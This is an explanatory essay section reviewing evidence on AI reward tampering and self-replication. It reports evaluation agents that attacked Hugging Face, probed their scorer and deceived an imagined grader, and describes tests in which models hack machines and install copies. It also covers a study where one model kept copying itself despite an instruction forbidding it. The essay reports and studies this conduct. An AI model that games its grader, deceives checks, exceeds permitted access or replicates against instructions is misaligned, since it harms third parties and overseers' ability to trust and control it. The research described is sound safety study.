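The largest known case outside a designed experiment occurred in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research scientist investigated the agents' reasons in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Of 100 agents that joined when participation was rising fastest, about 60 had the main motive of understanding or getting access to the program that would score them. For about 30, the main motive was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

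The counts are rough because an AI model did the classifying, the investigators had no time to check it in detail, and they thought the two motives often overlapped. Still, 97 of the 100 showed some interest in the scorer, and many agents had concluded that their assigned task was impossible. They knew the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

The agents were plainly trying to satisfy the grader they imagined. They believed it would check how they had reached their answers, and they put much of their effort into passing that check by deception. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a check. The agents also ran experiments to learn how the score was produced, which resembles the behaviour that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne predict.

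It doesn't follow that the agents wanted reward for its own sake. Their instructions set passing as the goal, and passing an evaluation doesn't necessarily lead to reinforcement. Some also gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. Many of these agents thought their own attempts were already spoiled, so they often gave up little, but an agent that cared only about its own reward would have had no reason to give up anything. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings, so this behaviour could be a habit that carried over from those settings.

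### Can a model copy itself, and does it try?

Research on replication has concentrated on whether models are able to replicate. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released *RepliBench*, a set of tests of what a model would need to spread across the internet. The model would have to obtain its own weights, install itself on new machines, acquire money or computing power, and keep its access to those machines. The paper describes 86 tasks in 20 families.

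The best model at the time had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when only the hardest versions counted. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds on 7 per cent of attempts meets it if the attempts are independent. Models did well at renting computers, but they failed identity checks and struggled to set up copies that would last.

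AISI reported in December 2025 that the best success rate on 11 of the evaluations had risen from under 5 per cent in early 2023 to over 60 per cent by summer 2025. These were separate, simplified tasks, and a real attempt would need several successes in a row. If four independent stages each had a 60 per cent chance of success, all four would succeed only about 13 per cent of the time. AISI mainly uses the tests to identify models that probably can't replicate because they fail the component tasks.

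A later study by Palisade Research, a US organisation, tested the whole sequence. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reported that, in the experiments, models broke into computers, installed working copies and used them to attack further machines. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reported that the best models' success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year. The companies' closed models installed the weights of Qwen, an openly available model, rather than their own. In the terms used for formal agents, they produced a successor rather than a copy, and it might not share their goals.

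Neither *RepliBench* nor Palisade's test measures whether models are inclined to replicate. A model that can replicate when given that task may never do so otherwise. AISI wrote in its December 2025 report that there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously, as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure the inclination to replicate more directly, by testing 21 models without telling them to replicate. In one task, a model had to keep a busy online service fast, which it could do by starting more copies of itself. Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 both made copies in all ten trials. Qwen made 66 in total, each time more than the task needed, while Claude made 20 and never more than the task needed.

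Zhang and colleagues describe a tendency towards uncontrolled replication in more than half the models, which infers a lot from the excess copies. Adding copies is an ordinary way to handle a busy service, so a model can make them without caring whether it has copies, and one that makes too many may have misjudged how many were needed. Letting the Qwen3-32b model reason before acting reduced its rate of excess copying from 100 to 80 per cent, which fits poor judgement at least as well as a desire to replicate.

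In a more telling variation, the instructions forbade the models to use the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then copied itself in 20 per cent of trials instead of 90, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, but Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself every time. The instructions also asked for a fast service, so even this result may show only which of two conflicting instructions a model prioritizes.

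### Which formal assumptions this bears on

The theorems in which agents seize control of their reward assume that the agent scores its future by reward. None of these experiments establishes that a trained system does this, so AIXI's behaviour is a poor guide to what such a system will want. Self-grading models learned the policy that Africa and Ting's lemma gives for a reward maximiser, but reinforcement alone could have produced it, without the models wanting reward. Designers who leave the reward channel open to tampering during training therefore have reason to expect tampering, even if Turner is right about the system's motives.

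Ring and Orseau simply assumed that an agent can discover where its score comes from. That assumption looks much more plausible now, because models reason about their graders without prompting, and OpenAI's agents put great effort into investigating theirs.

If a trained system wants something other than reward, the results about goal preservation become more relevant. Turner's robot leaves the button alone only because it judges the change as a realistic agent would, and policy-gradient training doesn't guarantee that a robot will judge changes this way. A robot that does might also resist retraining.

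The replication tests concern the assumption that an agent can copy itself. Palisade's results make that assumption reasonable for current models, at least on vulnerable machines. They don't show how a model would weigh its copies' rewards. The behavior of the agents that gave up their own scores fits poorly with any theory in which each copy counts only its own reward.
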